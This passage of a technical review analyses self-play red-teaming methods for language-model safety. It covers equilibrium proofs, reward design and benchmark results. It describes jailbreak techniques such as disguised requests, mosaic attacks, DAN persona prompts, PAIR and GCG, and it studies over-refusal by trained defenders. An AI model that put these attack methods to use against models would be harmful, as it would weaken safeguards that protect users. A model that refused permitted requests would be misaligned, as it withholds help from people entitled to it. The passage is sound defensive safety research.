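The attacker gets the negative of the defender's reward, plus 0.5 if it uses the required format and minus 0.5 if it doesn't. Once it reliably uses the format, the two rewards add up to 0.5, so the game is constant-sum. There is no KL penalty.

The table satisfies the theorem's main assumption, since a refusal always scores at least 0.5. It departs from the theorem by making the reward depend on the seed, which the defender never sees. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless prompt, the defender earns 0.5 by answering it safely and 1.5 by refusing. The conclusion about safety still holds, because safe replies score at least 0.5 and unsafe ones at most −0.5 whatever the seed. But the defender can't always tell from the prompt whether refusing is the better choice.

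The defender trains for 15 steps while the attacker stays frozen, then they swap, and this alternation continues for 200 steps in total. The defender writes four replies to each prompt, and the update favours those that score above the group's average. This roughly searches for the best reply to that prompt, as the first equilibrium condition requires. The attacker then trains against the frozen defender as if it already gave the best replies, which approximates the second condition.

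However, the defender is trained only on prompts that the attacker writes. Its replies to other prompts depend on how well that training generalises, and those are the prompts on which a subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter than a Nash equilibrium.

### How far the trained models are from the guarantee

Wen and colleagues compared MAGIC with Self-RedTeam on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using Qwen3Guard to judge the replies. The first four rows give the attack success rate in percent, and the last row gives the share of harmless prompts the model answered.

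| Test | Before training | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 36.5 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 |
| HarmBench, disguised requests | 36.3 | 23.7 | 5.5 |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 25.0 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless lookalikes | 99.2 | 98.0 | 96.8 |

On the 14-billion-parameter version, MAGIC cut the success rate of WildJailbreak's disguised requests from 58.3% to 7.6%, but it also reduced helpfulness more. The share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 93.6% to 88.8%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction following, fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

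These are large improvements, but we can't credit them to the stricter equilibrium, because MAGIC also differs from Self-RedTeam in other ways. It uses separate models and a different judge, and it gives the attacker a head start.

The results also show that training didn't reach the equilibrium in the theorem. At a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no prompt could draw a reply that the judge would label unsafe. But the same judge used in training labeled the 7-billion-parameter defender's replies unsafe for almost one in five of WildJailbreak's disguised requests.

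Some attack methods not used in training had higher success rates. With GPT-4o as the judge, AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of attack strategies as it runs, succeeded on 54.7% of HarmBench's requests, while GCG succeeded on only 11.3%. In a test that spread each attack over several conversation turns, at least one of ten strategies worked for 85.4% of the harmful goals, down from 94.9% before training.

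Neither theorem covers prompts that the attacker cannot produce. The second step of Liu and colleagues' proof assumes the attacker can send any prompt, whereas a trained attacker writes only the kinds it has learned. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker's exploration depends heavily on its initial training and on how capable the model is.

Both theorems also define safety by the judge's score, which can vary with the choice of judge. On HarmBench's plain requests, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o gave almost the same attack success rate for the untrained model (25.0% and 25.6%) but very different rates for the MAGIC defender (1.9% and 13.4%). Overfitting to Qwen3Guard can't fully explain this gap, because the Self-RedTeam model, which trained with a different classifier, shows a similar one (4.7% and 19.4%). Wen and colleagues attribute such differences to GPT-4o's finer and stricter scoring.

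The paper describes the contest as reaching an equilibrium because, in matches between attackers and defenders from different stages of training, the attacker improved early on and then had increasing difficulty making progress. But all of those opponents came from the same training run, and an equilibrium requires that no other attacker could do better.

In a separate test on 600 harmful requests, the trained attacker was clearly better than an untrained one against models it hadn't trained with. It succeeded on 58.0% of requests against the original Qwen model, compared with 37.3% for the untrained attacker. Against MAGIC's own defender, the trained attacker succeeded on 9.0% and the untrained one on 10.5%. That difference of nine requests is too small to show that the untrained attacker is better, but there is no sign that training produced the best attack on this defender.

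Wen and colleagues also trained a defender against an attacker that stayed frozen after its initial training. This defender was safer than the full system on eight of nine measures of harmful requests, and let through 12.7% of WildJailbreak's attacks, compared with 19.8% for the full system. Liu and colleagues had found the opposite when they compared self-play with static attacks. However, their static attacks were a fixed set of prompts, while a frozen attacker can still write new ones.

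The full system's advantage was that it answered more harmless prompts. It answered 94.5% of those in XSTest, compared with 81.2% for the defender trained against the frozen attacker. A third defender, trained on undisguised prompts with no attacker, answered only 49.6% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak that resemble harmful ones.

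## Why can a defender that refuses everything still win?

A defender that refuses every request satisfies both equilibrium theorems. *Reflections and Fragments* also proves that when every request is harmful, no defender can do better than one that always refuses. La Malfa and colleagues had described this weakness for simpler games in *The Attacker in the Mirror* (2026), and the proof extends it to whole conversations.

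### The proof

The attacker has a harmful objective and a fixed number of turns in which to reach it. At each turn it sends a prompt, and the defender replies or refuses. The defender's payoff is −1 if the finished conversation is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The attacker's payoff is the same number with the opposite sign. The defender's average payoff is therefore

V = −P(the conversation ends in harm)

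The proof needs one assumption, refusal safety, which says that a conversation in which the defender refuses at every turn is never harmful.

1. V can't be greater than 0, because it is minus a probability.
2. A defender that always refuses gets V = 0 against every attacker. No defender has a better worst case, so this one solves the minimax problem, and the value of the game is 0.
3. Against this defender, the attacker gets 0 whatever it sends, so it can't gain by switching. The defender already has the highest payoff there is. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

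Formally, the refusing defender is in equilibrium with any attacker that plays a best response (Proposition 6.1). Every attacker strategy is a best response to this defender, so the equilibrium holds with any attacker, including one that sends gibberish.

The two payoffs add up to 0 throughout, so making a game zero-sum does nothing to exclude this outcome.

Training need not produce a defender that refuses everything. A defender that refuses harmful requests and answers everything else also gets a reward of 0, and it gains nothing by changing. But when the defender is unsure whether answering is safe, refusing has the higher expected reward. A refusal always gets 0, while an answer with a 1% chance of completing a harmful conversation averages −0.01. Any incentive to answer in such cases has to come from outside the game, for example from a KL penalty that keeps the defender close to a starting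 model that usually answers.

### Helpfulness as a separate objective

*Reflections and Fragments* proposes to measure helpfulness separately and to maximise it among safe defenders only. Let D₀ be the set of defenders that no attacker can ever make fail, whatever its harmful objective. Let B, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a conversation helps a user with a harmless objective. The problem is then

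max over defenders in D₀ of ( min over harmless objectives of E[B] )

This rule excludes every defender that can fail, then selects from the rest the one that gives the most help to its worst-served harmless user. The defender that always refuses belongs to D₀, but its B is 0, so any member of D₀ that gives every harmless user some help beats it.

Unlike a helpfulness bonus added to the reward, this constraint doesn't let a defender make up for an occasional harmful reply by being more helpful elsewhere. The constraint is extremely strict, though, and a language model can only come close to satisfying it, just as it can only come close to a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

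Under this formula, always refusing is still optimal if there is even one harmless objective that no defender in D₀ can help with at all, because every defender in D₀ then has a worst case of 0. Averaging over harmless users would avoid this, but it would allow a defender to be completely unhelpful to a few of them.

### How Self-RedTeam makes refusal costly

Liu and colleagues instead put harmless requests into the game itself. Self-RedTeam trains on 26,000 seed prompts from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the other half go to the defender unchanged. When rewriting a harmless seed, the attacker is told to make it look like an attack while keeping it innocent. Liu and colleagues call the harmless seeds critical, because a defender that faced only harmful prompts could refuse them all.

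The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, gives each exchange three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender's main reward is the sum of two terms. The first is h if the reply is harmless and −h if it is harmful. The second is r if the defender chooses correctly between refusing and answering, and −r if it doesn't.

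With h = r = 1, the defender's reward is:

| | Defender refuses | Defender answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Harmless prompt | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The table treats answers to harmful prompts as harmful and answers to harmless prompts as harmless. If the defender responds to a harmful prompt with general safety advice, and the judge doesn't count that as a refusal, the reward is 1 − 1 = 0. The rule therefore rewards a flat refusal more than a tactful redirection, whereas Safety Self-Play would score the two equally.

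The attacker gets the negative of each entry, so it can also raise its reward from −2 to 0 by making a harmless prompt look so suspicious that the defender refuses it.

This change breaks the second step of the proof, because refusing no longer earns the maximum against every attacker. Against a defender that always refuses, an attacker would get −2 from harmful prompts and 0 from harmless ones, so its best strategy would be to send only harmless ones. The defender would then gain by answering. On an even mix of prompts, refusing everything earns an average of 1, compared with 2 for a defender that always tells the two kinds apart.

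### When harmful and harmless requests look the same

Telling them apart may be impossible. Someone who asks for a convincing email telling staff to confirm their passwords might be preparing a security course or a theft, and both people could use exactly the same words. Suppose that a share q of such requests are harmful. Using the table above, the defender's average rewards are

- if it refuses: 2q + 0 · (1 − q) = 2q
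- if it answers: −2q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 4q

These both equal 2/3 when q = 1/3. The defender should refuse if more than a third of the requests are harmful, and answer if fewer are.

If the attacker chooses q and the defender refuses with probability p, harmful requests earn the defender 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 on average, and harmless ones earn it 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p. If these averages differed, the attacker would send only the kind of request that earns the defender less. They are equal at p = 2/3. At equilibrium, a third of the requests are harmful, the defender refuses two thirds of both harmful and harmless requests, and its average reward is 2/3.

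Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. For any positive h and r, the same calculation gives

p = (h + r) / (h + 2r)

which falls towards ½ as r grows but never reaches it. More basically, a defender that can't tell the requests apart refuses harmless ones with probability p and answers harmful ones with probability 1 − p. The two error rates always add up to 1. The reward decides how the defender divides its errors between the two groups, but it can't reduce the total.

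This is an idealisation, because most real requests contain some clue about their purpose. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker also can't choose q freely, because half of the seeds are harmful and it loses reward for turning a harmful seed into a harmless prompt or the reverse. But that restriction makes matters worse for harmless users. If ambiguous prompts are as likely to be harmful as the seeds are, then q = ½, and answering earns an average of 0 while refusing earns h, however large r is. The defender then does best by refusing every ambiguous prompt.

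The defender needs more information, and earlier turns of the conversation sometimes provide it. *Reflections and Fragments* is mainly about mosaic attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful objective into prompts that are each innocuous on their own. The last prompt may be identical to one a harmless user would send. The paper proves that a defender that sees only the latest prompt can rule out failure only by refusing that prompt every time, even when it comes from the harmless user. Remembering a fixed number of recent prompts isn't enough in general, because the revealing one may have come earlier.

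The proposed solution is a "watchman", a running record that the defender updates at every turn. It marks a point in the conversation as risky if answering there could lead to harm even if the defender refused everything afterwards. The defender refuses at risky points and answers at the others. This is safe because the defender's last answer comes at a point marked as safe and only refusals follow it, so the conversation can't end in harm. If the defender never answers, refusal safety guarantees that no harm occurs.

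Under further assumptions, including that helpfulness adds up turn by turn, this defender solves the constrained problem exactly. If the watchman makes mistakes, harm and lost helpfulness are still bounded. If it misses any given risky point with probability at most δ, a conversation of N turns ends in harm with probability at most Nδ, which is 3% for a 1% miss rate and three turns. If the watchman wrongly flags at most 5% of the points where a harmless user needs an answer, the defender keeps at least 95% of its helpfulness.

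But the result assumes that answering is safe whenever a harmless user needs an answer. It therefore doesn't cover the password email, because a course designer and a thief may have exactly the same conversation, with nothing in it to tell them apart.

### What Self-RedTeam achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five models, including a version of Llama with its safety training removed. The table gives percentages before and after Self-RedTeam training. The disguised requests come from WildJailbreak. XSTest consists of innocent questions with alarming wording, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of a stronger model.

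| Model | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests answered | XSTest harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 87.2 → 89.0 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 95.6 → 96.3 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 92.4 → 94.9 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
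| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 98.8 → 92.0 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

(Wen and colleagues' figures for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were lower because they used a different judge.)

None of the models came close to refusing everything. Four of the five answered more of XSTest's questions than before, but all five answered fewer of the disguised harmless requests, the ones that most resemble attacks.

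In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), one of the system's creators, describes the downside as "only a 5% increase in refusal". That fits the ordinary Llama model, whose refusal rate for disguised harmless requests rose by 4.8 percentage points, but the rate quadrupled, from 1.6% to 6.4%. For the model without safety training, it rose from 0.8% to 19.4%.

The safety gains were smaller against attacks that adapt to the defender. PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after each failure, succeeded 10.8% of the time against the trained 14-billion-parameter model, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns, still succeeded on 66% of its goals, down from 76%. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, so its defender gets no practice at spotting an attack that builds up over a conversation.

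Liu and colleagues also trained versions without some of the components, and the results suggest that the refusal reward alone doesn't prevent over-refusal. One version of the ordinary Llama model, which replied without first reasoning in private, let through only 2.4% of the disguised attacks but answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless requests. The Llama model without safety training answered 47.0% of the harmless requests. Both versions were trained with harmless seeds and a reward for answering them.

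With private reasoning, the ordinary Llama model answered 85.2% of the disguised harmless requests, and supervised training on ordinary requests raised that to the 93.6% in the table. This is roughly what one would expect from the calculation above, because a model that can't work out what a suspicious prompt is for does best by refusing it, and reasoning gives it a better chance of working that out. Qwen needed much less help, with its 14-billion-parameter version answering 94.8% without private reasoning.

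How much a model over-refuses also depends on which harmless requests it is tested on. The Llama version that refused nearly half of the disguised harmless requests answered 98.5% of the harmless requests in XSTest. A Llama model trained with LLM-LAT, a rival method that teaches a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations, answered 82.4% of the disguised requests but only 0.4% of those in XSTest. No plain harmful request from HarmBench succeeded against the LLM-LAT model, so it would look like a perfect defender on that score alone.

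### Why the game needed supervised data

The refusal reward measures whether the defender answers a harmless request, but not how good the answer is. Liu and colleagues found that training on the game's rewards alone could make a model worse at ordinary conversation. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 36.9% to 21.0%.

The researchers therefore added 30,000 examples for the model to imitate during the game. Half used harmless requests from WildJailbreak and half used general requests from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The starting model wrote the replies and then, in a separate step, the reasoning that might have led to them. Imitating these examples helps the model keep its original way of replying. With them, the win rate recovered to 38.1%.

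The reasoning format, rather than the zero-sum game, was probably the main cause of the drop. Training the same model on a fixed set of attacks, with no opponent, lowered its win rate almost as much, to 22.5%. Self-play without private reasoning or supervised data left it at 37.7%. The other four models show the same pattern to varying degrees.

Adding the supervised data raised the success rate of WildJailbreak's disguised attacks against the 14-billion-parameter model from 27.2% to 37.2%. In four of the five models, it raised both the success rate of attacks and the share of disguised harmless requests answered. In the Llama model without safety training, it lowered both, so every model improved on one measure and got worse on the other.

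This makes it hard to say how much of Self-RedTeam's low over-refusal comes from the game. Half of the supervised examples show the model answering harmless requests from the same collection as the test, though the test uses disguised versions. Even with the supervised data, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about things like length and format, fell from 80.4% to 74.3%. Its score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, didn't change.

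### Training on harmful requests alone

Safety Self-Play is much closer to the game in Proposition 6.1. Wang and colleagues trained it only on harmful goals, so a defender that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

The models trained with Safety Self-Play didn't refuse everything. On OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts designed to catch models that refuse too readily, the Qwen2.5-7B version refused 25.3%, the Llama version 24.6% and the Mistral version 24.1%. With four other defences, Qwen refused between 29.6% and 36.2%.

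Wang and colleagues conclude that their method strikes a favourable balance between safety and usability. But they don't give a refusal rate for the undefended models, so it's unclear how much training increased refusals. Training added about 20 percentage points if the original Qwen model refused 5% of these prompts, but almost nothing if it refused 24%. The figures also can't be compared with Self-RedTeam's, because Liu and colleagues used different harmless prompts.

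It isn't clear what kept these models from refusing everything. One possibility is that harmless requests never came up in training, so the model was never directly rewarded for refusing them and mostly kept its earlier tendency to answer. The model could also earn the full reward by safely redirecting a harmful request, so it didn't have to learn to refuse outright. Wang and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

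*Reflections and Fragments* reports refusal rates before and after self-play training on multi-turn conversations. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate against the defender based on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 15.4% to 7.3%, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. For a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, attack success fell from 42.1% to 36.2% and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.

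By a rough calculation, if each defender had refused more requests at random, harmful and harmless alike, until it reached its new refusal rate, attack success would have fallen to about 14.6% for Qwen and 37.7% for Gemma. Qwen did far better than that, so it must have learned to recognise attacks. Gemma did only slightly better, and its refusal rate varied a lot between the three checkpoints tested, so most of its apparent safety gain could have come from refusing more of everything.

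## What happens when one model plays both sides?

Self-RedTeam and Safety Self-Play use one model as both attacker and defender. A Nash equilibrium depends on what each player could gain by changing its own strategy alone, but with shared weights, a change that improves the attacker may also alter the defender.

The toy game from the first section gives an extreme case. Suppose a single number, θ, sets both the share of attacks that use fiction and the share of exchanges in which the defender specialises in spotting fiction. The table of success rates implies that the attacker's reward pulls θ upwards with a force of 0.4 − 0.8θ, and the defender's with a force of 0.8θ − 0.2. These forces always add to 0.2, so training raises θ until it reaches 1.

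The attacker then always uses fiction and the defender always looks for it, so the training log would show a 10% attack success rate. An outsider who split the request instead would succeed 50% of the time, but the attacker can't switch to splitting without the defender also switching to look for it.

A language model is far less constrained than this, because it has billions of weights and can behave very differently under different instructions, even with the same weights. The harm from sharing weights therefore depends on how tightly training ties the two roles together.

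### Normalising each role separately

A shared model also has to learn from two sets of rewards that point in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise the advantages of each role separately. For role P, they calculate

(A − mean of A over role P) / (standard deviation of A over role P + ε)

where A is the reward minus the KL penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

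Suppose the attacker sends four harmful prompts, and the defender refuses three and answers one. With the reward values used earlier, the defender gets 2, 2, 2 and −2, and the attacker gets −2, −2, −2 and 2. The table compares normalising all eight rewards together with normalising each role's four separately.

| | Each failed attack | The successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, roles together | −1 | 1 |
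| Attacker, roles separate | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| Defender, roles together | 1 | −1 |
| Defender, roles separate | 0.58 | −1.73 |

With separate normalisation, the one successful attack counts three times as much as each failure for both roles. It is the most informative exchange in the batch because the attacker can learn to repeat the attack and the defender can learn to resist it.

The difference is larger if all four attacks fail. Normalising the roles together gives every attack an advantage of −1 and every refusal an advantage of 1, although no attack did better than another. Normalising them separately gives every exchange an advantage of 0. The updates from joint normalisation would cancel out over many batches, because subtracting a constant adds no bias, as shown in the first section. In any single batch, though, they make the attacker less likely to repeat the attacks it wrote.

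Normalisation keeps one role's rewards from swamping the other's, but it can't stop the two roles from needing different changes to the same weights.

### The equilibria that training can't tell apart

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) argue that Self-RedTeam's equilibria include useless defenders, and that sharing weights removes much of the pressure on the defender to improve.

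Their argument about equilibria uses the game from Liu and colleagues' theorem, in which harmful replies score −1, safe replies score at least 0 and refusals score exactly 0. Let M be the set of malicious prompts, meaning those for which no safe reply scores above 0.

One extreme case is an oracle, a defender that gives the best possible reply to every prompt. The oracle would get a positive score on any prompt outside M, so the attacker does best by sending only prompts from M. The oracle then scores 0 and can't do better, so this attacker and the oracle form an equilibrium.

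At the other extreme, a defender that always refuses is also in equilibrium with an attacker that sends only prompts from M, because the defender can't earn more by answering those prompts than by refusing them.

The defender's payoff is 0 in both of these equilibria, although La Malfa and colleagues describe them as the ones with the highest and lowest payoffs for the defender. The payoffs must be equal because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same average reward. Both equilibria can also have the same attacker. The two defenders differ only on prompts outside M, which this attacker never sends, so the rewards don't favour the oracle.

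For the refusing defender, they assume that the attacker stays close to a reference attacker that sends only prompts where answering can't score higher than refusing. They prove that if the attacker moves a share δ of its probability to other prompts, the average score against any given defender changes by at most 2δ. With δ = 5%, the defender could therefore gain at most 0.1 by answering. Refusing is then nearly optimal, but an exact equilibrium requires the gain to be 0, which they add as a further assumption.

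Both derivations treat the attacker and defender as separate players and don't depend on shared weights, so giving each role its own model leaves the refusing equilibrium in place. Self-RedTeam penalizes refusal by using harmless seeds, which this simplified game leaves out.

### What self-consistency means

La Malfa and colleagues argue that a model playing against itself drifts towards self-consistency, a state in which its attacks no longer put real pressure on its defences. They derive this from the signs of the updates.

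- When the defender resists an attack, training makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. They argue that the model learns to avoid prompts it can already handle, without discovering fundamentally stronger ones.
- When an attack succeeds, training makes the attack more likely, while also changing the weights to remove the weakness that the attack exploited.

They expect the gradients to conflict because both changes apply to the same weights, leaving the model in "a stagnant middle ground" where it is mediocre in both roles.

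This worry is plausible, but the signs of the updates alone don't establish it. Two separate models would get updates with the same signs, because adversarial training is meant to make failed attacks less likely and fix exploited weaknesses. The argument also leaves out the instructions that distinguish the roles, which the paper mentions in a footnote and omits "without loss of generality". Those instructions allow a shared model to write a prompt in one role and refuse it in the other.

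The paper also calculates how a step that improves the defender affects the attacker's reward. The effect depends on the inner product of the gradients of their two objectives, which is positive when the gradients point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing ones. Because the paper defines one objective as the negative of the other, this inner product can never be positive. Improving the defender therefore lowers the attacker's reward in any zero-sum game, whether or not the two share weights.

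To isolate the effect of sharing, let g_A be the update that improves the attacker's prompts and g_D the update that improves the defender's replies, each using only its own role's reward. A shared model applies both at once, with a step size η. For small steps, the gains are

- from better attacks: η(‖g_A‖² + g_A · g_D)
- from better replies: η(‖g_D‖² + g_A · g_D)

With separate weights, the inner product g_A · g_D disappears from both lines. Sharing weights slows learning in both roles when this product is negative and helps both when it is positive.

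The attacker's average reward rises by the gain from better attacks and falls by the gain from better replies. The net change is η(‖g_A‖² − ‖g_D‖²), where η is the learning rate and g_A and g_D are the attacker's and defender's gradients, because the inner products of the two gradients cancel. Reward curves therefore can't show whether the roles are interfering with each other, at least over small steps. To find out, researchers have to measure the gradients or test each role against outside opponents.

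### How strongly the gradients conflict

*Reflections and Fragments*, which shares several authors with *The Attacker in the Mirror*, measured the conflict on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that it reduced the squared norm of the combined update by 0.9%.

A more common measure of conflict is cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. The squared norm of the combined update is

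‖g_A + g_D‖² = ‖g_A‖² + ‖g_D‖² + 2 g_A · g_D

If the 0.9% is relative to updates at right angles, and the two updates are equally large, their cosine similarity is −0.009. The angle between them is about 90.5 degrees, and by the formulas above each role learns 0.9% more slowly than it would alone. If the self-consistency argument were right about how strongly the gradients oppose each other, the cosine should be much closer to −1.

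The reduction in gain isn't necessarily so small for both roles. If the attacker's update is ten times as large as the defender's, the same 0.9% reduction corresponds to a cosine of about −0.045. The defender's gain then falls by 45%, while the attacker's falls by less than 0.5%. This may partly explain why separate normalisation helps, since it keeps the two roles' advantages on the same scale.

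A small conflict between the roles can also be statistically reliable without mattering much. In a space with millions of dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles. With 30 million weights, the cosine between them typically has a magnitude of about 0.0002, so a cosine of −0.009 would clearly differ from chance. That would be good evidence that the roles conflict, but showing that the conflict noticeably weakens either one would require comparing trained models.

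Even if the average conflict is small, it could also be larger in particular layers or at particular stages of training, and small effects can build up over hundreds of steps. The measurement comes from a system for multi-turn attacks, so the conflict could be larger or smaller in Self-RedTeam, where each attack is a single exchange.

When each role has separate weights, the cosine between the attacker's and defender's updates is exactly 0, because each update changes only its own role's weights. *Reflections and Fragments* reports that the conflict reappears when the two updates are projected back into the full model's weights. So the roles still need opposing changes, but one role's changes no longer alter the weights the other uses.

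### Separate adapters on a frozen model

As a remedy, La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. They freeze the original model and give each role its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen ones. The adapters use LoRA, which represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full training adjusts 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 32 adjusts two matrices of 4,000 by 32, or 256,000 numbers.

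Each role's update changes only that role's adapter. The rewards, instructions and judge are the same as in Self-RedTeam, but the defender's learning rate is three times the attacker's. The roles still affect each other because the attacker determines which prompts the defender trains on.

*Reflections and Fragments* proves that, under a standard smoothness assumption, a small enough step along the defender's gradient improves the defender against a fixed attacker. But during training the attacker changes too, so the result doesn't guarantee that the game converges or that the final defender is safe.

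### Results with Qwen2.5

La Malfa and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and compared them with Self-RedTeam, which trains all the weights. The first three tests for each model in the table measure attack success rates in percent. DAN is a set of prompts telling the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. XSTest measures the share of harmless requests answered, and reasoning is the average accuracy on five benchmarks.

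| Model | Test | Before training | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | WildJailbreak | 94.9 | 88.5 | 72.1 |
| | DAN | 67.7 | 60.3 | 32.0 |
| | HarmBench, disguised | 24.1 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| | XSTest, harmless | 96.0 | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| | Reasoning | 74.5 | 67.1 | 73.8 |
| 7B | WildJailbreak | 89.7 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| | DAN | 61.3 | 42.3 | 38.3 |
| | HarmBench, disguised | 23.4 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
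| | XSTest, harmless | 91.2 | 88.8 | 88.4 |
| | Reasoning | 85.0 | 81.8 | 84.7 |
| 14B | WildJailbreak | 84.5 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
| | DAN | 64.7 | 46.7 | 44.6 |
| | HarmBench, disguised | 11.9 | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| | XSTest, harmless | 98.4 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| | Reasoning | 87.4 | 87.8 | 87.4 |

The adapters are clearly better than Self-RedTeam only for the smallest model, where they score better on all seven measures of harmful requests in the paper's main results. At 7 billion parameters, each method is better on three measures and they tie on one. At 14 billion, Self-RedTeam is better on five.

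Interference between the roles could produce this pattern if larger models have more room to keep the roles apart, but so could the difference between training adapters and training every weight. With Self-RedTeam, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on a common-sense test fell from 69.9% to 50.3%, and La Malfa and colleagues suggest that fully fine-tuning small models for safety may cause them to lose other skills.

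The comparison also depends on a weak version of Self-RedTeam. Liu and colleagues reported that their training cut the success rate of WildJailbreak's attacks on the 3-billion-parameter model by 32.7 percentage points, but in this comparison it falls by only 6.4 points. The over-refusal results differ too. After training, all three Qwen models answered more of XSTest's harmless requests in the original results and fewer in these. The testing conditions must have differed somehow, because even the untrained models have different scores.

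Even the adapters' effect on over-refusal is uncertain. The 7-billion-parameter model answers 88.4% of XSTest's harmless requests in the main results but 91.5% in a later breakdown, and the paper's claimed improvement over the untrained model is based on the higher figure.

Some of the adapter runs also collapsed, typically producing models that printed a string of exclamation marks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, an adapter of rank 32 worked reasonably well after 50 steps. After 100 steps, it answered only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, and HarmBench's scoring counted 98.4% of its disguised attacks as successful. The judge's rewards were still zero-sum in these runs, so zero-sum rewards don't rule out this kind of degenerate outcome.

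The main results for that model come from a rank-16 adapter instead. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing between adapters, so the published scores may make the model look somewhat better than it is.

### Testing attackers against other opponents

The best evidence for separate adapters is the strength of their attackers. La Malfa and colleagues gave each trained attacker 100 harmful requests to disguise, sent the disguised requests to the untrained Qwen model of the same size, and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. They also tested each method's attacker against the other method's defender, a form of cross-play. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

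| Match | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam attacker against the untrained model | 18 | 9 |
| Adapter attacker against the untrained model | 35 | 24 |
| Self-RedTeam attacker against the adapter defender | 6 | 6 |
| Adapter attacker against the Self-RedTeam defender | 17 | 18 |

Against the same untrained model, the adapter attackers succeeded more often than the Self-RedTeam attackers, by 17 and 15 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance even with only 100 requests. The cross-play results are harder to interpret because the Self-RedTeam defender, which La Malfa and colleagues conclude is "markedly more permissive", faced the stronger attacker. At 7 billion parameters, the adapter attacker succeeded 2.7 times as often as the Self-RedTeam attacker against the untrained model and 3 times as often in cross-play, so the difference between the attackers could explain almost all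 of the gap. Also running each attacker against its own method's defender would help separate the effect of the attacker's strength from that of the defender's permissiveness.

The adapter attackers also repeated themselves less and wrote much longer prompts, averaging 233 tokens versus 59 with 3-billion-parameter models and 251 versus 90 with 7-billion-parameter ones. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the transcripts, the smaller Self-RedTeam attacker often gave advice such as "make the prompt more detailed" instead of writing an attack, while the larger one wrote coherent attacks but disguised them poorly.

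According to the self-consistency argument, a model that plays both sides should be a weak attacker. But when an attacker has forgotten how to carry out its instructions, full fine-tuning may be the cause. Shared models are also not always weak attackers. The one trained with Safety Self-Play was about as effective at attacking as Jailbreak-R1, which is built only to attack.

### What sharing saves and what it may teach

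*The Attacker in the Mirror* claims up to 100 times greater parameter efficiency in its abstract. This is consistent with the rank 16 adapter for the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 125 million trainable parameters, or 0.9% of the total. The adapters used for the main results are about 30, 90 and 56 times smaller than the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, respectively. The largest adapter took five hours to train on three H200 GPUs.

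These savings come from using adapters, not from separating the roles, and a single shared adapter would save more. The paper's conclusion also describes the saving as a reduction in memory, but the frozen model still has to be loaded. Only the memory for gradients and other training state shrinks in proportion to the number of trained weights.

Using one model for both roles takes considerably fewer computing resources than training two full models. Liu and colleagues found that self-play needed no more GPU memory than training a defender alone on fixed attacks. It took 44–48% longer because the attacker had to write new prompts and the model trained on 50% more examples.

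Sharing might also improve learning. A model that has practised disguising harmful requests may be better at recognising them, and learning to recognise disguises may lead it to use subtler ones when it attacks. In the formulas above, this would make g_A · g_D positive. Wang and colleagues add that separate attackers are less able to expose weaknesses specific to the model being trained.

An ablation of Safety Self-Play supports using one model as both attacker and defender. The table gives the success rate of GCG attacks, in percent, with separate models and with one shared model.

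| Model | Separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Mistral3-8B | 11.0 | 8.5 |

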